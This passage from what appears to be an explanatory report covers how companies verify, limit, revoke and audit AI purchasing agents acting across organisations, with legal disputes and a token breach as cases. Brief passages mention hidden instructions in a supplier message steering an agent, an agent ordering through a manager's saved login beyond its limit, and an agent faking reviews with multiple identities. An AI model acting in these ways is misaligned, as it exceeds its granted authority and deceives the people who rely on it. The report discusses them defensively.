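In step 5 of the token exchange, the supplier could rely on the token because it already accepted the manufacturer's server as a trust anchor, the starting point for checking credentials. Without that acceptance, a valid signature shows only that somebody's key signed the token. A fraudster could create a key, claim to be the manufacturer and produce equally valid signatures.

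Reece separates the supplier's task of obtaining the manufacturer's public key from its task of establishing that the key belongs to the manufacturer. Software can handle the first task completely, for example by looking up the key in a public directory. The second depends on somebody having connected the key to a real company at some point.

| Remedy | How the supplier checks the agent | What it needs beforehand | Main weakness |
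|---|---|---|---|
| Federation between identity providers | Its identity system accepts tokens from the manufacturer's system | A link between the two identity systems | Every new pair of companies needs a link |
| Cross-domain token grant | Its own server checks the manufacturer's token and issues a local one | A server that already accepts the manufacturer's issuer | The two companies may interpret permissions differently |
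| Signed credential | It checks the signatures itself, using published keys | A way to find the keys and someone to vouch for them | Shared infrastructure is immature, and news of a withdrawal may arrive late |

Federation suits a manufacturer and its regular supplier, which have a contract and can configure their systems once. It becomes laborious in a larger market because, as with separate contracts, each pair of organisations has to set it up.

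A cross-domain grant makes the supplier's side easier to manage. The manufacturer's agent presents its token to the supplier's authorization server, which can reduce the permissions or shorten the expiry before issuing its own token. The supplier's ordering, invoicing and delivery systems then need to trust only that server. The server must still recognise the manufacturer's issuer, so the grant doesn't solve the problem of establishing trust between organisations with no prior relationship.

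Signed credentials come closest to letting one organisation check the authority of another's agent. A trade association could sign a statement that a certain key belongs to a manufacturer, and any supplier that trusts the association could check it. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies voluntarily adopt decentralised identifiers, which do not depend on one central registry, and verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that recipients can check. But they note that commercial platforms have no incentive to identify agents outside their control, and that agents people run on their own machines have no comparable organisation to issue their credentials.

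None of the remedies removes the risk at first contact, though Reece argues that companies need to face it only once. After the supplier has confirmed the manufacturer's first key, the manufacturer can sign each new key with the previous one. The first check should be stricter when more is at stake. A key published on the manufacturer's website may be enough for a price enquiry. Before shipping $20,000 of goods on credit, the supplier should confirm the key with the manufacturer, using contact details from an independent source.

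### A spending limit that changes during a deal

An agent's authority can be verified and still be out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a server purchase in which a manager cuts the agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through. Suppose the agent receives its authority on Monday, the manager lowers the limit on Wednesday, and the agent is ready to accept a price of $18,000 on Thursday. Whether it goes ahead depends on whether it has checked its authority since the limit changed.

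| Design | Last check before the deal | Limit applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the start | Monday, 9 a.m. | $20,000 | The agent commits the company to $18,000 |
| 15-minute tokens | Thursday, no earlier than 10:45 a.m. | $10,000 | The system blocks the order |
| Fresh check at commitment | Thursday, 11 a.m. | $10,000 | The system blocks the order |

With one check, the agent makes the deal 21 hours after the manager corrected the limit. Fifteen-minute tokens would prevent that, but the old limit could still apply for almost 15 minutes after a change, or 7.5 minutes on average if managers make changes at random times. If the manager lowered the limit at 10:50 and the agent's current token dated from 10:46, the token would remain valid until 11:01 and the order would go through.

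Short-lived tokens also help only if the server looks up the current limit each time it issues one. If it copied Monday's limit into every new token, the agent would get a new expiry time but keep the outdated limit. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a one-time event that does not closely link the old token to the new one. Withdrawing the old token therefore does not necessarily cancel the new one, although a system can be built so that it does.

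Checking the agent's authority when it commits to an order closes most of the gap and takes one request, whereas renewing a token every 15 minutes over the 74 hours from Monday morning to Thursday's deal would take almost 300. The manager could lower the limit in the moment between the check and the order, so the contract still has to cover orders already under way.

When the manufacturer's server checks an order at commitment, it could also give the supplier better evidence by signing an approval for that particular order, listing the item, quantity, total price and delivery date. A token that included the $20,000 limit would reveal how much the manufacturer was prepared to pay, while the approval would reveal only the terms the supplier had already agreed. The supplier could reject an order that did not match those terms.

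Reece proposes similar rules for human approvals. Each approval should cover one exact action, and the recipient should accept it only once. If the connection failed after the supplier accepted an order and the agent resent it, the supplier could recognise the duplicate. A rejected order should not use up the approval, or somebody could waste a manager's approvals by submitting orders that almost matched them.

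### Withdrawing an agent's authority

Revocation means withdrawing authority already granted and making the withdrawal take effect wherever the agent might use that authority. The supplier needs its own way to check whether the authority has been revoked, because an attacker who controls the agent can skip the agent's check.

The supplier could check every request with the manufacturer's server. Reece argues against this because it adds delay, fails when the server is unavailable, and lets the manufacturer see when and where anyone uses the authority. Alternatively, the supplier could download a signed list of withdrawn credentials every ten minutes and refuse to rely on a copy more than 30 minutes old. An attacker could then use a withdrawn credential for at most 30 minutes after the manufacturer added it to the list.

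The choice should depend on what the agent is doing. A half-second call to the manufacturer is a reasonable delay when confirming an $18,000 order, which the manufacturer would expect to know about anyway. For thousands of price enquiries an hour, a stored list is more practical. Reece's draft requires systems to be able to decide without a live call, which seems too restrictive if it discourages companies from making live calls for large, infrequent purchases.

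Withdrawing the purchasing agent's authority may not stop the agents it has already started. The freight agent's token came from a separate exchange, so it may remain valid. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent also send a stop signal to the agents working for it. They suggest automatic time limits on those agents in case they keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped.

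### Authorised orders for the wrong valves

An agent can pass every check and still buy the wrong thing. For example, the order for 400 brass valves instead of steel ones was within the agent's $20,000 limit. A drawing specified steel, but nobody had written that requirement into the agent's permissions.

Bucci and Lu describe this gap between a credential and what the person granting it intended. Connecting agents to more tools does not close it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, is a common way for agents to find and use software tools. Xiong, Liu and colleagues point out in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) that a description of a tool and how to use it does not guarantee that a particular use is authorised, safe or consistent with company policy.

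Misunderstandings can grow as a task passes from one agent to another. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow from the study of organisations the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. Suppose an engineer asks for valves suitable for hot water at a good price. The purchasing agent tells a second agent to find the cheapest suitable valves, and the second tells a third to accept any equivalent product. Each instruction seems reasonable, but the requirement that the valves suit hot water has been lost.

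Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous, and then challenge it or ask a person. This would help with the valves if the third agent asked which materials counted as equivalent. Asking too often would slow down routine purchases, so the manufacturer would have to choose which uncertainties justified interrupting someone.

More precise permissions can deal with predictable mistakes. Fortune (2026) describes an approach to consumer payments in which the agent's provider keeps the customer's original request and turns it into limits that other systems can enforce. A signed record links the customer's account, the agent and the task. In one example, an agent shopping for a shirt may search for 15 minutes but may not buy anything or pass on purchasing power. The manufacturer could likewise authorise a part number, or specify the valve's material,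 size and temperature rating. Such limits work less well for open-ended tasks, such as finding a better supplier.

A person could approve the order instead, but the approval is only as reliable as the information on the screen. If the screen shows only "400 valves, $19,200", the manager may approve brass valves without realising it. Reece distinguishes proof of what a system prepared for the approver from proof that it appeared on the screen. Neither proves that the approver understood it.

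Reece's requirements do not cover two other failures. A message from the supplier might contain hidden instructions that cause the agent to misuse authority it really has. Or the agent might have a valid token with a $10,000 limit but place the order through the manager's saved login, which has no limit. The token would pass every test even though the agent did not use it to place the order. The manufacturer therefore needs to remove other credentials from the agent's working environment as well as issue the right token.

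### How much the supplier needs to know

Identifying agents reduces privacy. A supplier could learn from a detailed token who works in the manufacturer's purchasing department, which outside agents it uses and how large its budget is. If the agent uses the same identifier with every seller, the sellers could combine their records and work out that the manufacturer is developing a new product.

Jones and colleagues advise including only necessary data in a token, and allow a pseudonym in place of a user's name. The supplier may need to know that the manufacturer authorised the order, but it rarely needs to know which employee did. The manufacturer can keep the employee's name in its own records in case of a dispute.

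Selective disclosure lets an agent prove one fact from a credential while withholding others. Reid and colleagues give the example of certifying that a buyer has enough funds without revealing its bank balance. In a simple version, the issuer combines each fact with a random number, converts the result into a code that nobody can practically reverse, and signs the list of codes. The agent gives the supplier the facts it chooses to reveal and their random numbers. The supplier recalculates the codes for those facts and checks them against the signed list.

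With this simple version, the agent can disclose only facts that the issuer included. If the credential lists a balance of $84,000, the agent cannot prove that the balance exceeds $20,000 without revealing the exact figure. The bank would have to add "more than $20,000" as a separate fact, or the companies would need a more complicated cryptographic proof.

The same choice arises with a chain of agents. The draft by Prasad and colleagues includes options to disclose the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. Hiding the earlier agents protects the manufacturer's business relationships, but then the supplier cannot see whether a company it distrusts took part.

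Even a well-designed credential cannot hide what the order reveals, such as a delivery address and perhaps an unusual part number. Sellers can also link purchases if the agent presents the same key or signature each time, so the agent may need a new credential for each seller. A powerful seller can also refuse to trade unless the buyer discloses everything.

Anonymity also makes it easier for one operator to pose as several. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers several identities and uses them to give itself good reviews. They propose linking every agent to a verified principal, but a buyer who values privacy may want to avoid that link. A registry could reduce this conflict by verifying each principal, issuing it one pseudonym per marketplace, and revealing its identity only under agreed conditions, though everyone would have to trust the registry.

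The privacy objection is strongest when the information concerns individual employees, spending limits or households buying sensitive products. It is much weaker for the identity of a company buying on credit, because the supplier has to know whom to invoice.

### What companies can use now

RFC 8693 is a published IETF standard, so the manufacturer can already issue tokens that identify both a manager and an agent. Most work on longer chains is still in draft. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its authors update or replace it. The draft on workload credentials has progressed further than most, because an IETF working group has adopted it.

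The other drafts address different gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent agents in several kinds of token. Prasad and colleagues want recipients to be able to verify the chain of actors. IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) combines tokens tied to keys with consent, revocation and checks on the chain. Companies that build on any of these may have to change their systems when the drafts change.

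Reece's draft lists ten requirements but does not specify a technology to meet them. It is an individual submission without formal IETF backing. Reece argues that no widely deployed system lets one company check a narrowing chain of authority from another without contacting that other company, while also supporting revocation and joint audit records. The gaps in RFC 8693 are consistent with that claim, but the draft discusses broad classes of technology and does not test particular products.

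Reece also has a financial interest. *Morgan Reece's Statement about IPR related to draft-reece-wimse-cross-org-delegation* (2026) discloses a pending patent application on authorising agents' actions, although Reece has offered a royalty-free licence to anyone who implements the specification. The early results are developers' reports on their own work. Two projects met several parts of the human approval requirement, but neither could carry it through the chain of delegation. Reece reports an implementation of all ten requirements but leaves the details to later documents.

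*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending existing sign-in standards with linked tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation between them. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper for a proposed project on applying identity standards to AI agents and asked for comments. The paper placed no requirements on companies.

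Working examples of agent identification are easiest to find within a single network. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026 for some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards. The merchant and both banks can recognise that an agent made the purchase, but this depends on the companies already belonging to the same card network.

General-purpose tools are less advanced. According to AI Pulse Daily Brief, a roadmap published by MCP's maintainers in August 2026 lists delegation for agents working without a person present as ongoing work, with no fixed dates. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing tasks between agents, uses "Agent Cards" to describe what each agent can do, but Xiong and colleagues consider how to validate these cards at scale an open question. Citing South and colleagues, Reid and colleagues warn that identity systems may tie customers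 to one vendor, and that no institution is clearly responsible for making different vendors' systems work together.

When dealing with its regular supplier, the manufacturer can still give the purchasing agent its own identity, issue short-lived tokens that name both the agent and its principal, and require a new approval for each binding order. It would be wise to avoid long chains of agents from different companies until the standards for checking them have settled.

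## Admitting another organisation's agent and limiting what crosses

A supplier that can check the purchasing agent's credentials still has to decide what access to give it. It probably designed its ordering website for people, who look at a few products, place an order and leave. An agent with a customer's login could request thousands of prices in an hour, read every past invoice and change the delivery address. The supplier can refuse the agent, admit it on the same terms as a human customer, or admit it as a declared agent with its own limits.

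A supplier loses little by refusing agents if few of its customers use them. It bans them in its terms and blocks any it recognises. This makes sense for custom parts or changes to bank details, where a mistake is expensive and a phone call is easy. The supplier still loses some orders, though, and the ban doesn't stop agents that the supplier fails to recognise.

Admitting the agent as an ordinary user requires no new software, and every customer's agent can start work immediately. But the supplier then can't slow the agent down without also slowing the customer's staff, and in a dispute it can't tell from its records whether the agent or a member of staff took an action.

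A declared agent identifies itself and gets its own permissions. The supplier might allow it to make 500 price requests a day and place orders of up to $20,000 from the standard catalogue, but not to change an address. The supplier has to build and maintain these rules, which is worthwhile for regular customers. The rules also have to permit most routine business. If a declared agent can only request prices, the manufacturer's staff will be tempted to give it their own password.

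### Whether the user's permission is enough

In two disputes over shopping agents, customers wanted to use an agent on Amazon and Amazon objected. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that obeyed those terms could not log in to a customer's account to buy anything, so its maker had little reason to disclose it.

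The first dispute concerns Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop for the user, made by the AI company Perplexity. In October 2025 Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and identify its agents. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction*, Perplexity replied that an agent inherits its user's permissions. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

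On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Comet from Amazon customers' accounts. She found that a user's permission did not necessarily amount to authorisation from Amazon, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a precedent from 2016, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Facebook revoke another company's access even though users had shared their logins with that company.

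The Ninth Circuit soon suspended Chesney's order, and on 4 August it threw the order out. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next. The judges held that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions, so it was the user who accessed them.

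The judges described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that they kept the ruling narrow. It covers access under the hacking laws on the facts before them, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, for example for causing harm. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

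Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026), a federal judge in California dismissed part of the amended case but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims. The August decision relied on a description of software running on the user's own machine, so a court could rule differently on a version that works another way.

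The second dispute began on 20 September 2026, when Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched earlier that month. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon objected that Meta had not told it that Muse would use its store, that Muse did not identify itself, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse keeps passwords in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. In September the companies were still in talks, and Amazon would not say whether it might sue.

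Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse runs inside a secure virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. If Meta runs that machine on its own servers, Meta's equipment requests the pages from Amazon, which could make it harder for Meta to rely on the Comet ruling.

Amazon has legitimate reasons for wanting a say in whether outside agents can shop on its site. It has to protect accounts even when it cannot see that an outside agent is using them, and its chief executive has complained that shopping agents often get prices wrong. Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which normally gets a restaurant's agreement before taking orders for it. The comparison is only partly fair, because a delivery app comes between the restaurant and the diner, whereas a shopper who sends Muse to Amazon already has an account there and could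 place the same order by hand.

Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping agents out. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) notes that agents could send shoppers to other stores and cost Amazon advertising revenue. Amazon's own agent for buying from other sites identifies itself, but brands have to opt out if they don't want it. Amazon wants Meta to follow a stricter rule, under which stores must opt in.

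After these rulings, a user's permission can defeat a claim under the hacking laws, at least in the western states and for an agent like Comet on a desktop computer. That permission doesn't give the agent a right to enter, so Amazon can still block it and try to enforce its terms. Customers may be exposed too. In comments on McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether a site could now bring claims against users, and warns that more restrictive terms could put people at legal risk for ordinary browsing.

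A sensible rule would let customers use an agent for anything they could do themselves, provided it identifies itself and keeps to reasonable limits on speed and volume. A site should have to justify a total ban, particularly if it runs a competing agent. The rule is harder to defend for a small supplier, which may not be able to afford the controls and whose customers can easily buy elsewhere. The manufacturer and its regular supplier can settle the question with one sentence in their contract.

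### Why a label is weak proof

Amazon asks agents to identify themselves in the user-agent string, a short piece of text sent with each web request. Any program can put any text there, so an agent can claim to be Chrome, and a program that copies prices for a competitor can claim to be the manufacturer's purchasing agent. If a site gives better treatment to a particular label, everyone has a reason to use that label.

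An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine compares the label to asking people to state their name at an unmonitored door. The label cannot later prove who sent a request or show whether somebody altered it, and it contains no information about what the agent is allowed to do. Signed credentials would work better, but companies have not yet adopted a common form for agents. Amazon instead recognised Muse by patterns in its traffic, which the article considers expensive and unreliable. Meta could change those patterns in an update, and an innocent customer's browser might match them.

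A label is still useful for sorting honest traffic. The supplier could count visits from agents that label themselves, send those agents to a simpler version of its catalogue, and treat a false label as a breach of its terms. But it should require a signature before it shows a customer's private prices or accepts an order.

### How one vendor's permissions exposed hundreds of companies

Admission often lasts much longer than a single order. When a company connects an outside product to its records, it usually grants a standing permission, and the product's vendor stores the access token. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft's Drift product to get into its customers' records.

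Drift was a chat agent for company websites. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, the software in which they kept customer records. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from these businesses between 8 August and at least 18 August. Google later told reporters that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Each had decided separately to admit Drift, but all of their permissions depended on one vendor's security.

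Any customer could have disconnected Drift from its own records, but had no reason to until somebody warned it. Salesloft and Salesforce could act for everyone, and on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse, they revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. The intruder had also used Drift's email connection to read a very small number of accounts. Google revoked the tokens for that connection, and on 28 August it advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in the product as compromised.

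The internet company Cloudflare published its own account, *The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers* (2025). It received its warning on 23 August, three days after the revocation. The intruder had copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases, in which customers sometimes pasted passwords and keys. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the copied text and replaced them all. It accepted responsibility for choosing the tool, even though the failure began outside the company.

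Another company, Okta, had trusted the same vendor. It reported that the intruder had tried to reach its Salesforce records and failed, because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses, even with a valid token.

The manufacturer should therefore keep a list of every outside product with standing access to its systems, including ones that no longer seem important. Each permission needs an owner and an expiry date, and should cover only the records the product uses. The manufacturer also needs to know how to withdraw a permission without relying on the vendor, which may be slow to notice a problem. Reviewing permissions takes staff time, and expiry dates will sometimes interrupt a connection that people still need.

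### Limits on information

The companies can also limit what an admitted agent learns and where it can send information. One way is to keep a separate working context for each counterparty. An agent's working context is the material its model can draw on at a given moment, such as instructions, messages and stored notes. If the supplier's agent negotiates with two manufacturers in the same context, it might tell the second what the first agreed to pay. Telling the agent to keep prices confidential helps, but it is safer to keep each manufacturer's prices out of the context used for the other.

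This separation has to include long-term memory and search tools, or the agent may retrieve the confidential price from a shared file. It also requires extra storage and some repeated work, because the agent has to load each customer's records afresh. The agent also cannot use what it learns from one customer to serve another better, even when sharing it would be harmless.

Placeholders protect information that the agent must use but does not need to see. The manufacturer's software could replace an engineer's name and phone number with "Contact 17" before the model sees them, then restore the real details when it sends the delivery instructions to the freight company. Payments can work similarly. Muse shops with a single-use card number, as Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reports, so a seller does not receive the customer's usual card details.

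The manufacturer has to protect the list that matches placeholders to real people, and a mistake in it could send goods to the wrong place. The agent may also do its job worse. If a placeholder hides the whole delivery address, the agent can't tell whether the site has a loading dock. Leaving the city and the type of building visible would help, although a rare product going to a small town may still identify the buyer.

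The software that carries the agent's messages should block any destination that isn't on an approved list, because the agent might misread or ignore an instruction. For valve purchases, the manufacturer could approve five suppliers, two freight companies and its own accounting system. Its agent would then miss a cheaper sixth supplier until somebody approved it. The manufacturer could let the agent read new sellers' public catalogues through a search service that removes confidential details from its searches, and require approval before the agent messages those sellers.

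The list also has to cover the agent's own vendor, which may receive more information than its customers expect. A lawsuit filed on 27 November 2026 alleges that Perplexity's Comet browser kept sending the company the full address of every page a user visited, even after the user had switched off access to browsing history. These addresses can include search terms, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. A manufacturer with the same concern could test which servers its agent contacts before giving it confidential drawings.

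A list of approved destinations does not prevent an approved partner from misusing what it receives. Drift's customers, for example, had all approved Drift. For sensitive information, the manufacturer needs to limit what each message contains as well as where it goes.

### How many orders people should approve

Human approval is the most familiar limit on commitments, and the staff time it takes is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose the manufacturer's agent makes 200 purchases a day and a person has to approve any above $5,000. If 5% exceed that amount and each review takes 12 minutes, staff spend two hours a day reviewing 10 purchases.

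Halving the threshold to $2,500 would increase the work, but not necessarily by half or even double it. The result depends on how many purchases fall between the two amounts. Small purchases usually outnumber large ones, and a simple way to represent this is to assume that, for thresholds in this range:

Share of purchases above T = 5% × ($5,000 / T)ᵃ

Here T is the threshold, and a larger value of a means large purchases are rarer relative to smaller ones. Halving the threshold multiplies the number of reviews by 2ᵃ.

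| Assumed value of a | Share above $2,500 | Reviews per day | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20 | 4 hours |
| 1.5 | 14.1% | About 28 | About 5.7 hours |
| 2 | 20% | 40 | 8 hours |

Under the middle assumption, the manufacturer needs almost three times as much staff time. It can replace this assumption with its own figures by counting last year's purchases above each amount.

The extra reviews may still be worth paying for. Under the middle assumption, the average purchase between $2,500 and $5,000 is worth about $3,400. At $50 an hour for a reviewer, a 12-minute review costs $10, or about 0.3% of that amount. The lower threshold would pay for itself if reviewers prevented losses of more than about 0.3% of the value they checked, for example by stopping one completely wasted purchase of average size in every 340.

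That calculation assumes that people review the 28th purchase as carefully as the first. Under time pressure, they may start approving everything, and the manufacturer would then pay for reviews that prevent very little. It could check for this by occasionally including a faulty test order and counting how often reviewers catch it. If they miss many, hiring another reviewer or raising the threshold may help more than lowering it.

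A threshold based only on value also misses some risks. An agent could split an $8,000 purchase into two $4,000 orders, perhaps without intending to avoid review, so the software should add up orders to the same seller over a day or a week. A first purchase from a new supplier may need approval even if it costs $300, while a $6,000 repeat order for the usual valves may not need a 12-minute review.

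### A delay before an order becomes final

A delay gives people time to catch mistakes in orders that nobody reviewed beforehand. The agents could agree on an order at 10 a.m. and treat it as provisional until noon, so that either company could withdraw before then. Unlike an order with a cancellation clause, a provisional order is not yet binding. A delay is especially useful before a payment that neither side can reverse.

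A delay works only if somebody checks the orders while they are provisional; otherwise it just makes deliveries later. The manufacturer might send each engineer a list of pending orders for their project, so that the engineer who specified steel valves could notice that the agent had ordered brass.

The delay also burdens suppliers. If the manufacturer's 200 daily purchases arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, a two-hour delay leaves about 50 of them provisional at any time. Suppliers have to reserve stock for those orders without knowing whether the sales will go through, and may charge more as a result. Prices can also change during the delay, so the companies have to agree whether the original price still applies.

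They could apply the delay only to purchases that are hard to reverse, such as custom parts, and let standard valves ship immediately if the seller accepts returns. An urgent order to fix a broken production line could skip the delay if a named manager approved it.

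## Keeping joint records and monitoring the whole system

Spending limits, approvals and delays restrict what an agent can do, but the companies also need to find out afterwards what it did. Suppose the manufacturer, its software vendor and the supplier each kept complete logs of the order for 400 brass valves that should have been steel. They might still be unable to work out where the mistake happened.

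One reason is that each company uses its own identifiers. The manufacturer files the purchase under a request number, the vendor under a session number and the supplier under an order number. If the agent placed three similar orders that morning, nobody can be sure which session produced which order.

Differences between the organisations' clocks can also make records show events in the wrong order. Suppose a manager lowers the agent's spending limit at 11:00:00 by the manufacturer's clock, and the supplier's log shows that the supplier accepted an order at 10:58:30. If the supplier's clock is two minutes behind the manufacturer's, the supplier actually accepted the order at 11:00:30, after the limit had changed.

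The handover may be missing from both logs. The manufacturer's log ends when its agent sends a message, and the supplier's log may begin only after its software has turned that message into an order. If the software misread the material, neither log contains the step that went wrong.

Kühlewind (2026) writes in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that system logs, tracing tools and authorisation systems each capture one aspect of an agent's work. Companies have no common way to connect what a user wanted, who delegated authority, which permissions applied at the time and what the agent did.

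Running the agent again is a poor substitute for a record, because it may behave differently the second time. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 raised this problem and recommended common formats for documenting incidents and better ways to preserve evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

### Building a joint record

The companies do not need to merge their logs. They can each keep their own and add enough information to join them:

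1. The manufacturer gives the task an identifier when an engineer first requests the valves. Every company that works on the task copies the identifier into its records and passes it on.
2. Each company records its own segment of the work and signs it.
3. Each record includes a fingerprint of the record that led to it. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a record, and it changes if anyone alters the record.
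4. At a handover, the sender records what it sent and the recipient records what it received.
5. Each company sends the fingerprints of its records to a shared log, which accepts new entries but no changes. The log's operator returns a signed receipt.

For the valves, the joint record might contain these entries:

| Record | Signed by | Content | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manufacturer | An engineer requests 400 valves to match a drawing that specifies steel | None |
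| 2 | Vendor | The purchasing agent asks a second agent to find 400 valves suitable for hot water | 1 |
| 3 | Vendor | The second agent orders 400 brass valves at $48 each | 2 |
| 4 | Supplier | The ordering system receives an order for 400 brass valves at $48 each | 3 |
| 5 | Supplier | The warehouse dispatches 400 brass valves | 4 |

The requirement for steel disappears between records 1 and 2, so the mistake happened on the buyer's side. Records 3 and 4 match, which suggests that the supplier understood the order correctly. If record 4 were missing, the companies would know to look for a lost message or a gap in the supplier's records.

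The links also show the sequence of events without relying on clocks. Record 4 contains the fingerprint of record 3, so record 3 must have existed first. This doesn't help with events that nobody linked, such as the manager's change to the spending limit. To link an order to the limit, the agent would have to look up the current limit before ordering and include the fingerprint of that limit's record in the order.

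Each entry in the shared log contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so later changes can be detected. If the supplier rewrote record 4 during a dispute, the new version would not match the fingerprint it had registered. Changing the registered fingerprint would break the link to every later entry. A dishonest operator could still show each company a different version of the log, so the companies should occasionally compare the fingerprints of their latest entries.

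The log cannot show changes that a company makes to a record before registering it. If the supplier has a week to register a record, it could alter the record in its own favour during that time. A deadline of a few minutes, with an exception for network failures, would leave much less opportunity for this.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with the signing key signed a record, but not that the record is true. The supplier could sign a statement that it had shipped steel valves when it had shipped brass ones. Anyone who stole the supplier's key could sign the same statement.

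The commitment is still useful because a supplier that signed a statement saying it was sending steel cannot later claim to have told the manufacturer it was brass. To check whether the statement was true, the manufacturer needs evidence from someone else, such as the freight company's description of the load or an inspection at the factory gate.

A company can also provide technical evidence, called attestation, about the system that created a record. Stronger forms of attestation can show which software was running and how it was configured. In the valve case, attestation could confirm that the vendor was running the version of its harness that the manufacturer had tested, but it could not explain why the agent chose brass.

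### The IETF proposal

Companies that trade with strangers need a common format for these records. The main proposal is *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF. In its example, a traveller's agent asks a booking agency's agent for a cheap flight, and the agency's agent contacts an airline's agent. The traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without connected records, the traveller cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault, or whom to ask for a refund.

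The draft proposes that each participant record its own behaviour, and that every request carry a shared task identifier and a reference to the previous event. It has four types of record:

| Record type | What it covers | Example from purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, replies, approvals and refusals, including dialogue between agents | The engineer asks for valves |
| Action | An operation, recorded where it took effect | The supplier's system accepts the order |
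| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and its limits | The purchasing agent lets a second agent request quotes |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | A manager cuts the limit from $20,000 to $10,000 |

Delegation tokens already identify who is acting for whom, but they don't show how permissions changed during a task. An auditor could sort the authorisation transition records by time to find the limit that applied at any moment. The companies would need this information after the server purchase.

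Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that the agent cannot be trusted. They want an independent service to sign and store the records, and the receiving company to record the request it observed instead of copying the agent's account of it. Attestation and a tamper-evident log are optional, so companies can choose how much evidence they need.

The draft also allows a simpler arrangement in which each company stores its own records and sends copies to the other over their existing connection. This requires more trust than an independent store, but it would suit the manufacturer and its regular supplier. Each would hold signed copies of the other's records, so neither could later change its own records without the other being able to tell.

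The proposal has large gaps, some of which it acknowledges. It cannot help if a company refuses to record what happened on its side, or if everyone involved colludes. It also covers only auditing after the event, not live monitoring or enforcement. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the first version, asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses a browser cookie, an API key (a code that identifies a program to a service) or another credential from outside the OAuth system. This is a practical concern for the manufacturer, because one old supplier website with an ordinary password could break the chain.

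The IETF has not adopted the proposal as a standard. In May 2026 Kühlewind requested a session to discuss forming a working group. The request was marked as declined on 6 July, and its public history contains no reason. A session did take place at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). The agenda included half an hour of open discussion on the group's scope and charter, followed by questions to the room. Neither the agenda nor Flanagan's article records an outcome, so anyone planning to build on the draft would need to check whether the IETF has since approved a group.

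NIST is also at an early stage. It received about 650 responses to its February concept paper on agent identity, and more of the standards community favours adapting existing standards than starting again, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). The industry still has to decide what evidence to require and when. Until then, two companies can agree by contract to share a task identifier and exchange signed receipts.

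### Thirty warnings that nobody sees

A joint record follows one task from company to company, but some harms become visible only when somebody compares many tasks, each of which looks normal on its own.

Suppose ten manufacturers buy parts through the same marketplace. In one week, each manufacturer's agent receives three messages in which a seller agrees a price and then asks for payment to a new bank account. Each company investigates only if it receives ten such messages in a week, so none of them investigates, even though the ten companies have received 30 in total and a single fraudster may be responsible for most of them.

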